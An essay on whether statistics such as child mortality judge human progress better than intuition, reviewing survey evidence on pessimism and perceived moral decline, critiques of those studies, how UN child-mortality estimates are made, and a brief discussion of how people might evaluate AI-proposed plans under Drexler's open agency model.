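# Whether measured indicators judge civilizational progress better than intuition

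## What it means to judge progress by figures or by intuition

Civilizational progress is improvement, over decades or centuries, in how well human societies live. People judge it mainly by measurements, such as death rates and poverty rates, or by a general sense of how things are going. The two often lead to different conclusions. In a 2026 survey across 34 countries for the Rockefeller Foundation, a philanthropy, nearly seven in ten people said the world had got worse. Yet the share of children who die before age five has fallen by about 60% since 1990, according to *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), a report by UN IGME, the United Nations group that estimates child deaths.

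The fall in child deaths does not show that the seven in ten people who answered "worse" were wrong, because a person could know every number in the UN report and still reasonably give that answer. The survey asked about the whole world, while the UN group estimated only child deaths. According to The Straits Times' *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions, less comfort with US*, respondents were judging a single year, one of war in the Middle East, whereas the fall in child deaths took more than three decades. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026), which announced the same estimates, also reports that the pace of reduction has slowed by more than 60% since 2015.

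### The terms

An *indicator* is a measured quantity used as a sign of how well a society is doing, such as the share of children who die before age five. A *series* is one indicator's values over successive years, such as that share for each year from 1990 to 2024. The choice of indicator affects the result. Mortality under five fell by about 60%, but mortality among newborns fell by 45%, so anyone who tracked only newborn deaths would report a slower improvement. Both percentages are estimates, and UN IGME warns of major gaps in the data, particularly in the countries with the heaviest losses.

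*Intuition* here means a person's judgment of how things are going, based on experience, memory and news, without consulting figures. Someone who answers a pollster immediately, after a week of headlines about the Strait of Hormuz, is using intuition. Such judgments can be positive. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide, people divided on whether life today is better* (2017) reports that 88% of people in Vietnam thought life was better than it had been fifty years before.

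A *proxy* is something people measure in place of what they care about, such as income in place of welfare. Happiness Lens' *Facts about progress*, a University of Edinburgh site's review of a book by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, criticizes nearly all writers on inequality for assuming that some financial measure will do, when wellbeing is what matters in the end. If health and happiness become more equal while wealth becomes less equal, someone using wealth as a proxy would wrongly conclude that wellbeing has become less equal.

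An indicator's *validity* is how well it captures what its users want it to stand for. A count of newborn deaths has high validity as a measure of whether newborns survive, but less as a measure of how kindly a society treats its children. Validity also differs from accuracy. A bank's record of a man's income may be accurate to the penny but a poor measure of how he lives. Gallup's *World More Satisfied With Efforts to Preserve Environment* (2026) reports that satisfaction with environmental protection was at its highest in twenty years, with a median of 57% across 140 countries, even as many environmental indicators worsened. That percentage may be an excellent measure of public approval, but it would have poor validity as a measure of the state of the rivers.

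The last two terms describe error. *Bias* is error that leans one way on average, and *noise* is scatter between judgments of the same case. Suppose that life expectancy in some country is 75, and that five people guess 65, 67, 68, 70 and 70. Their average is 68, so the bias is minus seven years, and the noise is the spread of the guesses around 68. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + variance

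where the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. For these five people the sum is 49 + 3.6 = 52.6. Polling five thousand such people instead of five would steady the average, because their scatter would cancel out, but it would do nothing about the seven years.

For *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), the polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries to compare 1975 with the present. Mexicans on average put life expectancy in their country at 71.8 years in 1975 and 68.5 today. The true values are 61.9 and 75.4. The average guess was therefore about ten years too high for the past and seven years too low for the present, which turned a gain of 13.5 years into a loss of 3.3. Bias distorts the perceived trend only when it differs between the two dates, so if the same people had guessed ten years too high for both, they would have had the trend exactly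 right.

Statistical series can have the same problem. A country that registers half of its infant deaths every year will still record the correct percentage decline, but if it registers half in one decade and nearly all in the next, its records may show a rise even though fewer infants are dying.

### Three questions that the debate merges

A question about progress can be whether a particular thing has improved, whether life as a whole has improved, or whether a proposed future would be an improvement. People switch between these questions within a single argument, usually without noticing, and evidence that answers one may barely help answer the others.

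Judging whether a particular thing has improved requires a count, or a sound estimate where nobody has counted. The definition has to stay fixed, and the figures at both dates have to cover the same population. Personal experience helps very little. If child deaths fell from nine in every hundred births to four, the change would be enormous. But in a village with twenty births a year, deaths would fall only from about two a year to about one, and chance alone moves the number by as much from one year to the next, so nobody there could be sure that anything had improved. People can still dispute definitions and coverage, but better data can in principle settle those disputes.

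Whether life as a whole has improved is harder, because somebody has to weigh one thing against another. Ordinary respondents seem to grasp the difference. In the survey that compared 1975 with the present, 52% told Ipsos that healthcare is better now, while 55% thought that people were happier then. There is no contradiction in that. Suppose that only two things matter, health and the natural environment, and that on some common scale health has gone up by 3 and the environment has gone down by 2. If health has weight *w* and the environment has the remaining weight 1 − *w*, the overall change is

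3*w* − 2(1 − *w*)

which is positive only when *w* is more than 0.4. Two people who agree on every measurement can then disagree about progress, and neither has made a mistake of fact. Many survey questions hide this step. When Ipsos (2026) asked people in 30 countries whether more things in the world are getting better than worse, and 39% thought so, it asked them for a tally without giving them a list of the things or any weights.

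The weights matter in real cases. Kenny, who studies development at the Center for Global Development, admires Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. In his 2018 review of the book, *It's Not As Bad As All That*, he points out that much of the recent gain in income, health and education took place in countries that restrict liberty and free expression, such as China and Ethiopia. How good that record looks depends on how much one values free expression, which can't be determined by counting school places.

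Researchers can avoid choosing how to weigh different aspects of life by letting each person do the weighing. The Cantril Ladder does this by asking people to rate their own lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. These ratings are evidence about life as a whole, but a young person today may have a different idea of "the best possible life" than her grandmother did, and the surveys leave out children who died before the age of five. Anyone claiming that life as a whole has improved needs several kinds of indicators, including people's own ratings, and an open argument for how to weigh them.

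Counting cannot show whether a proposed future would be an improvement, because nothing has happened yet. The evidence has to be a forecast of what the proposal would bring about, together with a judgment of how good that would be. Such a forecast requires knowledge of causes, which a data series alone does not supply. Kenny quotes the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote in 2017 that he doubted both the figures on falling poverty and illiteracy and the claim that privatization and similar policies had brought the improvements about. Kenny fairly criticizes him for distrusting data that did not suit him. The doubt about privatization is a separate matter, though, and it is more important for anyone choosing a policy, because if the series is right and the explanation is wrong, repeating the policy will not repeat the result. Better evidence would come from trials, from comparisons between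 places that adopted a policy and places that did not, and from models that have forecast well before.

A proposal should also be compared with what would happen without it. In 2024, 4.9 million children died before the age of five. If child mortality keeps falling at its current rate, UN IGME projects 27.3 million such deaths between 2025 and 2030, or about 4.55 million a year. A plan under which 4.7 million children died each year would look like progress compared with 2024, but it would be worse than letting the current decline continue.

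### The two camps

Pinker is the best-known member of a group of writers who hold that most people's picture of the world is too dark and that long-run data on survival, income and schooling can correct it. Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician known for his lectures on global health statistics, belonged to the group until his death in 2017. Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts of long-run trends, is also part of it. Our World in Data (2025) reports that people who are pessimistic about the world are typically much more hopeful about their own lives. On the whole, the group does not claim that everything is fine. Happiness Lens interprets Pinker as a realist who wants people to take account of the changes that matter to them, whether or not they end up pleased.

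The critics are less united. Some dispute the choices behind the figures, such as where to set a poverty line. Others argue that a run of good decades is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, or that the usual indicators leave out much of what makes a life or a society good. Kenny, though sympathetic to Pinker, objects that he refuses to count inequality as a dimension of progress, and argues that conquest and slavery also helped make the modern world. Hardly any critic proposes relying on intuition instead. Graeber doubted the numbers, but in the same messages he asked where he could find numbers for the other side. Most of the disagreement is over how much weight to give figures when they conflict with other things people think they know.

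### When an AI system proposes the plan

The future discussed so far is one that people could more or less imagine, but an AI system might propose one that they could not. For such cases, Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes what he calls the open agency model. He contrasts it with the older picture of a single powerful agent that forms its goals, plans and acts within one opaque system. In an open agency, people give generative models a goal as a prompt, and the models produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the plans and help select among them. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions. People direct the process throughout.

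Drexler stresses that these terms describe roles, not the systems that fill them. Large and very capable models could fill any of the roles. The two that matter most here are the *planner*, which is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the *evaluator*, which is whoever decides whether to approve it. The evaluator can be people, other AI systems, or a combination in which AI critics advise and people decide.

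The arrangement depends on others being able to examine the plan. Drexler argues that this takes little extra effort, because the agents that carry out a plan must be able to interpret its description. Drexler says that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. That rule is sensible for a plan that is merely badly written, but it helps less with an *incomprehensible plan*, one whose steps or outcome people cannot understand well enough to judge directly. A planner might explain such a plan as clearly as possible and still leave readers lost, and rejecting every such plan would mean rejecting any good ones among them.

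If somebody had shown an Englishman of 1800 a plan for the next two centuries, he would not have understood the steps or most of the life at the end of them. He could have understood some figures, though. According to numbers that Kenny takes from Pinker, he had to work six hours to buy an hour of candlelight, while by 1994 half a second of work bought an hour of light. A third of children in the richest parts of the world once died before the age of five, and today 6% do in the poorest countries. He could have seen from these figures that the plan offered something he wanted, but he would have learned nothing from them about nuclear weapons.

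People who had to approve or refuse a plan they couldn't understand might rely on projected figures for much the same reason. Their intuition would be of little help, because nobody has lived in the world the plan would create. A projected number of deaths, by contrast, keeps its meaning however unfamiliar that world is. A projected poverty rate is less likely to, because it presupposes something like wages and prices. People can also use projected deaths to compare plans and to check a plan's progress. If the agents work in small steps, the evaluator can compare the deaths projected for the second year with those that occurred before allowing the third to begin. When the plan is first approved, however, there are no deaths to count, and the only number available comes from a model, quite possibly the planner's own.

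## How people misjudge whether the world is improving

Much of the evidence that people misjudge the state of the world comes from quizzes. Hans Rosling gave an early one to his global health students at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. It paired an Asian country with a European one in each of five questions and asked which had twice the other's child mortality. Someone guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Gapminder, the foundation that grew out of Rosling's teaching, reports that the students scored lower than that and that professors at the same institute scored about the same as guessers. It concludes that the students held false beliefs, because people who simply knew nothing would have done as well as guessers.

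Gapminder (2017) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Two polling companies used online panels to put twelve questions about the world to roughly 12,200 people in fourteen rich countries. Each question had three possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get four right on average. The respondents averaged 2.2. Only 10% of them got more than four right, and 15% got every question wrong. With random guessing, those figures would be about 37% and less than 1%.

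### How far the choice of questions shapes the score

The quiz also had a thirteenth question, about what climate experts forecast, which Gapminder left out of the results because 87% of respondents had answered it correctly. Including it raises the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still well below the 4.3 expected from guessing, so the omission hardly matters. But if the quiz had contained four questions as easy as that one, the average would have been 5.7 out of 16, slightly better than chance.

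The score therefore depends on who picks the questions and why. Gapminder says it looks for trends that have not reached a broad public, because it wants to know what to teach. That is a sensible way to find gaps in people's knowledge, but it can't show how large the gaps are on average. Measuring that would require drawing up a list of important facts first and then picking questions from it at random.

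A test from outside the foundation gave a milder result. In 2007 Bozorgmehr, Menzel-Severing and colleagues (2010), in *Global Health Education*, gave German medical students a quiz worth eight points, five of them for identifying which country in a pair had the higher child mortality. The 1,126 who answered averaged 3.6, a poor score for future doctors but still above the little over three points expected from guessing. Only 1.4% of the country's medical students took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

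The answer options also matter. For Gapminder's *The Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020), 1,036 people in four Nordic countries answered eighteen questions, alongside a smaller British sample. They averaged 3.2 correct answers, while random guessing would average 6. Sixteen of the questions have answers ordered from low to high, and the correct answer is always at one end. A cautious person who knows little and always picks the middle would get all sixteen wrong and score two in total. If seven in ten respondents did that and the rest guessed, the average would be exactly 3.2 without anyone holding a false belief.

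Caution can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, only one person in ten would choose the answer furthest from the truth. But nearly half of the British respondents and about a quarter of the Finns thought that more than 66% of the world's plastic waste ends up in the oceans, when the true figure is below 6%.

Even a real error of this sort may be weak evidence of how people judge progress. Only two of the eighteen questions, on suicide and on the number of people in low-income countries, are about change. The others are about current levels. Not all the errors were gloomy, either. Fossil fuels supplied about 81% of the world's energy, but most respondents thought the share was far lower.

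### The belief that people are getting worse

The largest body of evidence on judgments that are clearly about a trend concerns everyday morals. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) found 177 survey questions, answered by 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morals had changed. A majority saw decline on 84% of the questions, and the share of respondents who saw it was about the same in old surveys as in recent ones. Majorities also saw decline on 86% of 58 questions put to 354,120 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007.

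A bad mood alone does not explain the respondents' answers. They reported more decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, as people would if they thought the decline had been steady. They also made exceptions. For example, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 51% said the same about the treatment of people with physical disabilities.

Poll questions of this kind show how many people see a decline but not how steep they think it is. To measure that, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 698 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at three dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Liberals and conservatives both saw a decline, but conservatives saw a larger one. In another sample, older people reported a larger total decline since their birth than younger people did, but the same decline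 per year.

The most curious result came from 387 people who also rated periods before they were born. They thought that morals had been level until about the time of their own birth and had declined ever since. In 2024 the group Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology studies, repeated this part of the work with 533 people. Before the new data came in, Mastroianni told the group what would surprise him most, and one such result was no perceived decline between the year respondents turned 20 and the present. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) gives the outcome, which was very close to the original:

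| Change in average rating (7-point scale) | Original (387 people) | Replication (533 people) |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before the respondent's birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

The first two rows are statistically indistinguishable from no change. The replication makes it very likely that Americans perceive moral decline within their own lifetimes, but it did not test whether they are wrong.

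### Whether morals have in fact held steady

To test whether morals had declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 survey questions that asked Americans about the present, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before, or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. More than 4.4 million people answered these questions between 1965 and 2020, and pollsters asked each one at least twice, ten or more years apart. If morals had been declining, the answers should have got worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert report that they were stable, with the year of the survey explaining less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers on average, and less than 1% in almost every case.

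The blogger Scott Alexander objected to this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* One of the 107 questions asks whether most people can be trusted. The share of Americans who say yes has fallen from about 45% to about 30% over some fifty years, which looks like a serious decline. But the question counts as stable because the year explains only 0.8% of the variance. Alexander was not sure he had understood the statistics.

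He had, and the calculation is short. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share saying yes. With an average share of 37.5%, that comes to 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.234. If the share falls in a straight line by an amount *d* and the surveys are evenly spread over the period, the variance that comes from the year is *d*²/12. So the proportion explained is

*R*² = (0.15² / 12) / 0.234 = 0.008

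or 0.8%. The number is small because people differ so much within any one year that knowing the year hardly helps anyone predict a single person's answer. Even if trust collapsed from 75% to 25%, the year would explain only about 8% of the variance. A small *R*² does not show that nothing has changed.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran a Bayesian test, which has a similar weakness. They treated a trend as negligible if the coefficient for year was within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. On the trust question, a tenth of a standard deviation is almost five percentage points. If the model counted years one at a time, trust could fall by four points every year and the test would still classify it as stable.

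An average *R*² of 0.3% would imply a typical change of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or nine to ten percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. Respondents who compared 2020 with 2000 perceived a decline of about 0.7 standard deviations. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to be evidence against a moral collapse on the scale people describe, though not against a slow decline.

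The most damaging of Alexander's other objections seems to be about dates. Most of the 107 questions cover roughly 2000 to 2015. He found only one that goes back to the 1960s and three that go back to the 1970s, but people who miss the good old days usually have an earlier period in mind. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) refers to an earlier analysis in which the same blogger concluded that Americans' assessments of moral conditions had become more negative in the 1960s. Almost none of the 107 questions go back far enough to show a change at that time.

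The one question from the 1960s asks whether there is anywhere nearby that the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. About 34% said yes then and 37% do now, although the rate of violent crime is now about two and a half times as high as it was then. Alexander suggests that many people moved to the suburbs as crime rose, and so felt as safe as before. He doesn't claim that morals have declined, and he notes that violent crime is lower today than in 1990. He argues that poll answers can stay level while what they are supposed to track changes a great deal.

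Neither author appears to have replied publicly to the point about *R*². Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283* refers readers to an essay in Mastroianni's newsletter, Experimental History, for answers to some arguments, but the essay came out on the same day as the paper, before Alexander's criticism. In it, Mastroianni mainly answers the complaint that "morality" is too vague a word, saying that the results are the same when the question is about kindness, honesty or respect.

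The essay also describes better evidence, from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two or more players each choose between cooperating and taking advantage of the others. A team led by Mingliang Yuan compiled such experiments conducted from 1956 to 2017 and found that cooperation had risen by about ten percentage points. Mastroianni and Gilbert explained this research to people and offered them a bonus for estimating the change correctly. On average, people said that cooperation had fallen by ten points. Mastroianni admits that laboratory games for small sums are an odd sample of human conduct, but this result compares people's guesses with a measured trend and doesn't depend on *R*².

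### How bad news could produce a false decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two familiar tendencies could combine to make a steady world seem to be getting worse. People hear more bad than good about strangers, and the bad fades from memory faster than the good. Suppose someone hears 100 reports about other people this year, 70 bad and 30 good, so the present looks 30% good. Twenty years ago the reports were exactly the same, but the person has since forgotten half of the bad ones. That leaves 35 bad and 30 good, so the past now looks 30/65, or 46%, good. The person therefore perceives a 16-point decline even though the reports are the same.

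People have no memories of the time before they were born, so the fading-memory explanation predicts that they will perceive no decline over that period. Both the original study and the replication found this. The theory that each generation judges by the moral standards it grew up with predicts much the same thing, so this result can't be used to choose between the two explanations.

A second prediction is that people should see less decline, or even improvement, in those they know personally, because they hear mostly good things about them. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this with 283 people, who thought that individuals in general had become slightly worse since 2005, by 0.15 points, but that the individuals they knew had become better, by 0.23. The arithmetic above does not explain the perceived improvement. If people hear 70 good reports and 30 bad ones, then forget half the bad ones,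 the past still looks better than the present, at 82% good against 70%.

The explanation can produce the reversal, but only if good memories also fade, more slowly than bad ones, and people judge by the amount of good minus the amount of bad rather than by the share that is good. Suppose 70% of the good reports and 50% of the bad ones keep their force. For friends, the balance is 70 − 30 = 40 today and 49 − 15 = 34 in memory, so friends seem to have improved. For strangers, it is 30 − 70 = −40 today and 21 − 35 = −14 in memory, so strangers seem to have got worse. The experimental result is also fragile. Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded 217 of the original 500 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the perceived decline among people in general is no longer significant when those participants are included. They claim only that their explanation is a viable candidate.

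Independent evidence supports the point about news. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed trials in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. The effect is small, but it gives every editor who tracks clicks a reason to favour negative headlines.

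*News media and crime perceptions* (Mastrorocco and Minale, 2018) provides stronger evidence than clicks that the news changes what people believe about trends. Italian regions switched to digital television at different times, and after each switch viewers drifted away from the channels that carried the most crime stories. Concern about crime then fell, mainly among older people, who watch more television. Crime itself did not change with the switch, so viewers' earlier concern must have come partly from what they watched.

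### Assuming improvement in the absence of news

If bad news explains much of the gloom, people should be less gloomy about things they have heard nothing about. In *The Improvement Default*, Hillman, Antoun and Hauser (2023) asked Americans how various things had changed over obscure stretches of history, all of them times of decline, and found that people tended to assume improvement. One item was the happiness of Romans between 210 and 410. On a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means great improvement, the average answer was 4.46. When the item came with a short hint, such as "the decline and sacking of Rome", the average fell to 3.82.

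People might favour high numbers when they have no idea, or say what they wish were true. To test for this, the researchers ran a second version in which they reversed the scale and promised $50 to whoever came closest to the verdict of ten historians. The results hardly changed, at 4.53 without hints and 3.71 with them. In another experiment, 406 people guessed the order of five small events from a stranger's week or month. They tended to put the pleasant ones, such as petting a dog, towards the end.

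The most informative experiment used an invented city called Avalon, about which nobody could know anything beforehand. Everyone read a general description. Some then read signs that the city was improving, some read signs that it was declining, some read both, and some read nothing further. The average ratings were:

- no further information: 4.93
- signs of improvement: 5.57
- signs of decline: 2.84
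- both: 3.57

Hillman and colleagues had tested the two sets of signs in advance to make sure they were equally strong. If readers had given them equal weight, those who saw both should have given an average rating of about 4.2, slightly on the side of improvement. Instead, they gave an average rating of 3.57, judging that Avalon was declining. Giving the bad signs nearly three times the weight of the good ones would produce that rating.

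This helps explain why surveys find hope and gloom in the same people. When people know nothing about a subject, they assume things are getting better. When the evidence is mixed, as it is for almost everything in the news, the bad part dominates their judgment. But the assumption of improvement may be weaker outside these experiments. Most people know little about the decades before they were born, so they should assume that morals improved during them, but the rise in the first row of the table above is only 0.09 points.

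People can also be right about a trend, at least when it is familiar enough. *The dichotomy of progress* (Alkhanishvili, 2026) reports a 2023 face-to-face survey of 1,876 adults in Georgia. Asked how the world had changed over the past hundred years, 98% said fewer children now die before age five, but only 18% said life expectancy had risen, and 36% said the world's population had grown.

Those answers are hard to reconcile. When far fewer children die, average life expectancy rises, unless adults start dying much younger. Respondents may have taken "life expectancy" to mean the age that old people reach, and some may have been thinking of Georgia's own population, which has shrunk since the 1990s. The 82% who missed the rise in life expectancy also include those who said they didn't know, so not all of them believed it had fallen. It is reasonable to wait for a second survey, because Alkhanishvili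 collected the data himself, which works out at about twenty interviews a day for three months, and nearly 98% of the people he approached agreed to take part, an unusually high rate. But if the child mortality figure is even roughly right, general pessimism is too simple a description of how people err, since respondents did well on one trend and badly on another closely tied to it.

### Concepts that widen as cases become rarer

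Besides getting facts wrong, people may lose track of a trend because their definition of what they are judging changes along the way. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. The proportion of blue dots stayed at half for some participants and fell to 6% for others, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even after the researchers had warned them about the effect and offered them money to resist it. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening and harmless studies as objectionable.

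Suppose a town has 100 serious assaults and 400 incidents of pushing and shouting a year, and its residents call only the assaults violence. Over thirty years, the assaults fall to 20 a year, but the residents come to regard 80 of the lesser incidents as violence too. They will say there is as much violence as ever, and they will be correct by their current use of the word. Someone counting assaults under a fixed definition would report a fall of 80%.

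It is debatable whether the residents have made a mistake. A society that stops tolerating lesser harms may have learned something, and it would be perverse not to count them. The residents are mistaken, though, when they compare today's count under the wide definition with yesterday's under the narrow one. Judging coloured dots for a few minutes is also very different from forming public opinion over thirty years, and the experiment can't show how much of anyone's pessimism arises this way.

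The effect is also a problem for the study of moral decline, and Gilbert co-wrote both papers. The share of people who say that others treated them with respect could stay level while manners improve, if people count more things as disrespect as rudeness becomes rarer, or while manners get worse, if standards slip. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions ask about specific acts, and that the meaning of "stranger" or "line" is unlikely to have shifted in ten years. That is a good answer for the question about queues, but a weaker one for the question about being treated with respect.

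### Whether showing people the figures changes their minds

Writers such as Pinker and Rosling hope that people who see the figures will correct their picture of the world. Information can shift people's answers. A few words about the sack of Rome moved the average rating by as much as 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was smaller on a current political subject. Hillman and colleagues told some participants that racial equality in the United States had stalled, citing facts such as the wealth gap between Black and white households, which they said had not changed in two decades. Those participants still thought, on average, that equality had improved over the past twenty years, but they rated the period at 4.36, compared with 4.82 for participants who had read nothing.

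Support for policies to increase equality did not measurably differ between the two groups. Across all participants, those who saw more improvement in the past supported such policies less, and Hillman and colleagues take this as a sign that believing in progress makes people complacent. That is possible, but the researchers controlled only for general optimism. Conservatives may both see more progress on race and like these policies less, in which case neither opinion need cause the other.

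General education does not reliably help either. Alkhanishvili also asked respondents in the Georgian survey whether antibiotics work against viruses such as influenza, and 32% knew that they do not. The share was 30% among people with higher education and 35% among those with only primary schooling. Bozorgmehr and colleagues found that the German medical students who had taken a course in tropical medicine scored better, but they found no clear difference for those who had taken one in global health, the subject of the test. Students choose these courses, so the better scores may only reflect an existing interest.

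A larger experiment, reported in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015), suggests which figures do affect decisions. The researchers gave Americans information about inequality and taxes in a randomised online survey. Respondents became much more likely to call inequality a serious problem, but their views on most taxes and transfers barely moved. Support for the estate tax, however, doubled when the researchers told people how few estates pay it. Presumably, many had opposed the tax because they expected their own families to pay it, and changed their minds when they learned this was unlikely.

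## Mortality statistics and the case for trusting figures

Figures can correct people's beliefs about the world only if they are more reliable than those beliefs. Child mortality is a good test because writers such as Pinker and Rosling rely on it heavily, and because most child deaths happen in countries that record them poorly.

### Counting deaths that nobody registered

The under-five mortality rate is the probability that a newborn will die before age five, usually given per 1,000 live births. It is easy to calculate where officials register every birth and death. But *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (Sharrow, Hug and colleagues, 2026), the full version of UN IGME's latest report, had no registration data for 26% of countries. About 84% of low-income countries rely entirely on household surveys and censuses.

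In the best of these surveys, interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask women when each child they have had was born, whether the child is still alive and, if not, at what age it died. Demographers call this a full birth history. Censuses and many other surveys ask only how many children a woman has had and how many have died, so analysts must infer when the deaths happened, for example from the time since her first birth.

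A full birth history lets statisticians reconstruct mortality in the years before the survey. Most children born in the last five years have not yet turned five, so statisticians estimate the risk of dying at each stage of childhood and multiply the chances of survival. At the world rates for 2024, 17.2 of every 1,000 newborns die within 28 days, and 20.5 of every 1,000 children who reach that age die before they are five. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9828 × 0.9795, or 0.963, so about 37 newborns in 1,000 die before the age of five.

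Surveys that ask mothers about their children's deaths are biased in countries with severe HIV epidemics, because mothers who have died can't be interviewed. Children with HIV are more likely to die than other children, and their mothers are also more likely to have died, so the surveys miss many of these deaths. UN IGME corrects for this with assumptions about how long infected women live and how often they pass on the virus.

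Even after such corrections, surveys of the same country often give very different rates for the same year. UN IGME therefore fits a smooth curve to all the acceptable data for each country. It treats each observed rate as the true rate multiplied by an error, which in logarithms becomes a sum:

log(observed rate) = log(true rate) + log(error multiplier)

If the true rate is 100 and a survey gives 80, the multiplier is 0.8. Nobody knows the multiplier for a particular survey, but the model accounts for how large the errors from each type of source tend to be and gives better sources more influence on the curve. It uses no other information about the country, such as income or vaccination rates, so its estimates are less precise where data are scarce. Leaving out income also means that if a researcher finds child deaths falling as incomes rise, that pattern isn't simply an assumption built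 into the model.

The curve must then be extended to 2024, although only 41 of the 200 countries had high-quality data for that year. In low-income countries, the latest good data are eight years old on average. For a country with no good data since 2016, the 2024 figure is largely the old trend carried forward, with adjustments for known crises. If health care there got steadily worse after 2016 and nobody recorded it, the estimated rate could keep falling. According to UNICEF's *Key facts and findings* (2026), low-income countries had 31% of the deaths in 2024 but provide only 14% of the data since 1990, while high-income countries had 1% of the deaths and provide 22% of the data.

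UN IGME publishes an uncertainty range with each estimate. It estimates 4.9 million child deaths in 2024 (range 4.7 to 5.2 million) and 10.1 million in 2000 (range 9.9 to 10.2 million). Over the same period, the rate fell from 76.7 to 37.4 per 1,000. For that fall to be an illusion, the current data would have to miss about half of all child deaths while the data for 2000 missed none. An error that large is hard to believe for the world as a whole, though not for a single country at war.

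The ranges don't keep readers from being misled when they compare figures from different years' reports. UN IGME fits its curves again each year, so new data can also change its estimates for past years. Its previous report put deaths in 2023 at 4.8 million, which makes 4.9 million in 2024 look like a rise. Report's *Around 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, says UN* (2026), a Reuters story on an Azerbaijani news site, included the UN agencies' warning that the two numbers can't be compared directly. The Insider's *Детская смертность перестала снижаться* ("Child mortality has stopped falling") still called the 4.8 million a record low. WHO explained that child deaths continued to fall and that the new estimates are slightly higher because of new data and better methods.

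### What life expectancy measures

Child deaths also have a large effect on life expectancy. The usual figure, *period* life expectancy, is how long newborns would live on average if the death rates at every age in a given year never changed.

Suppose that a third of a population die at age 1 and everyone else dies at 60. Life expectancy is then

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 60) = 40.3 years

although nobody dies at anything like 40. If the share who die at age 1 is halved, it becomes

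(1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 60) = 50.2 years

That is a gain of ten years, though adults live no longer than before. Adults would have to live to almost 75 instead of 60 to produce the same gain without saving any children.

This effect shrinks as child deaths become rarer. If only 4% die at age 1 and the rest die at 75, life expectancy is 72, and saving all those children would add three years. The world is now in roughly that position, with a life expectancy of about 73 years, so most further gains will have to come from adults living longer.

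Period life expectancy also doesn't forecast how long people born that year will live. If medicine improves while the children in the first example are growing up, and the survivors live to 75, their average age at death will be about 50, ten years more than the figure for the year of their birth. An epidemic can lower the figure sharply for a year, even though nobody expects the epidemic to last a lifetime.

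### The long decline and the recent slowdown

Child mortality has fallen enormously over two centuries. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, an article for the campaign group ONE, report that more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024. UN IGME's data go back only to 1911, so the 1800 figure depends on other, thinner evidence. But even if that figure were twice the true rate, child mortality would still have fallen by about four-fifths since 1800.

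The recent slowdown is also too large to be noise. The rate fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015, with a range of 3.7% to 4.0%, and by only 1.5% a year between 2015 and 2024, with a range of 0.8% to 1.9%. The regional figures from Sharrow and colleagues show where this happened:

| Region | Deaths per 1,000 births, 2000 | 2015 | 2024 | Yearly decline, 2000–2015 | Yearly decline, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
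| Sub-Saharan Africa | 152.4 | 85.8 | 71.6 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 91.2 | 47.0 | 32.0 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 39.7 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 32.7 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| World | 76.7 | 42.9 | 37.4 | 3.9% | 1.5% |

The world rate (bottom row) fell by 1.5% a year after 2015, more slowly than the rate in any of the table's four regions, which together had 92% of the deaths. It fell more slowly because sub-Saharan Africa, where the rate is highest, had a growing share of the world's births. That share rose from about a quarter in 2015 to 31% in 2024, which pushed the world average up and offset part of the improvement within regions.

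To estimate the size of this effect, we can hold each region's share of births at its level at the start of each period. A rough calculation from the UN's regional figures then gives a yearly decline of about 4.3% before 2015 and 2.7% after it. The pace therefore dropped by a little over a third, compared with about 60% in the published rates. The published figure is correct for the survival of all the world's newborns, but many readers probably take it to mean how fast a child's chances are improving in a given part of the world, which the adjusted figure comes closer to describing. Both figures show a slowdown, and in sub-Saharan Africa the pace nearly halved.

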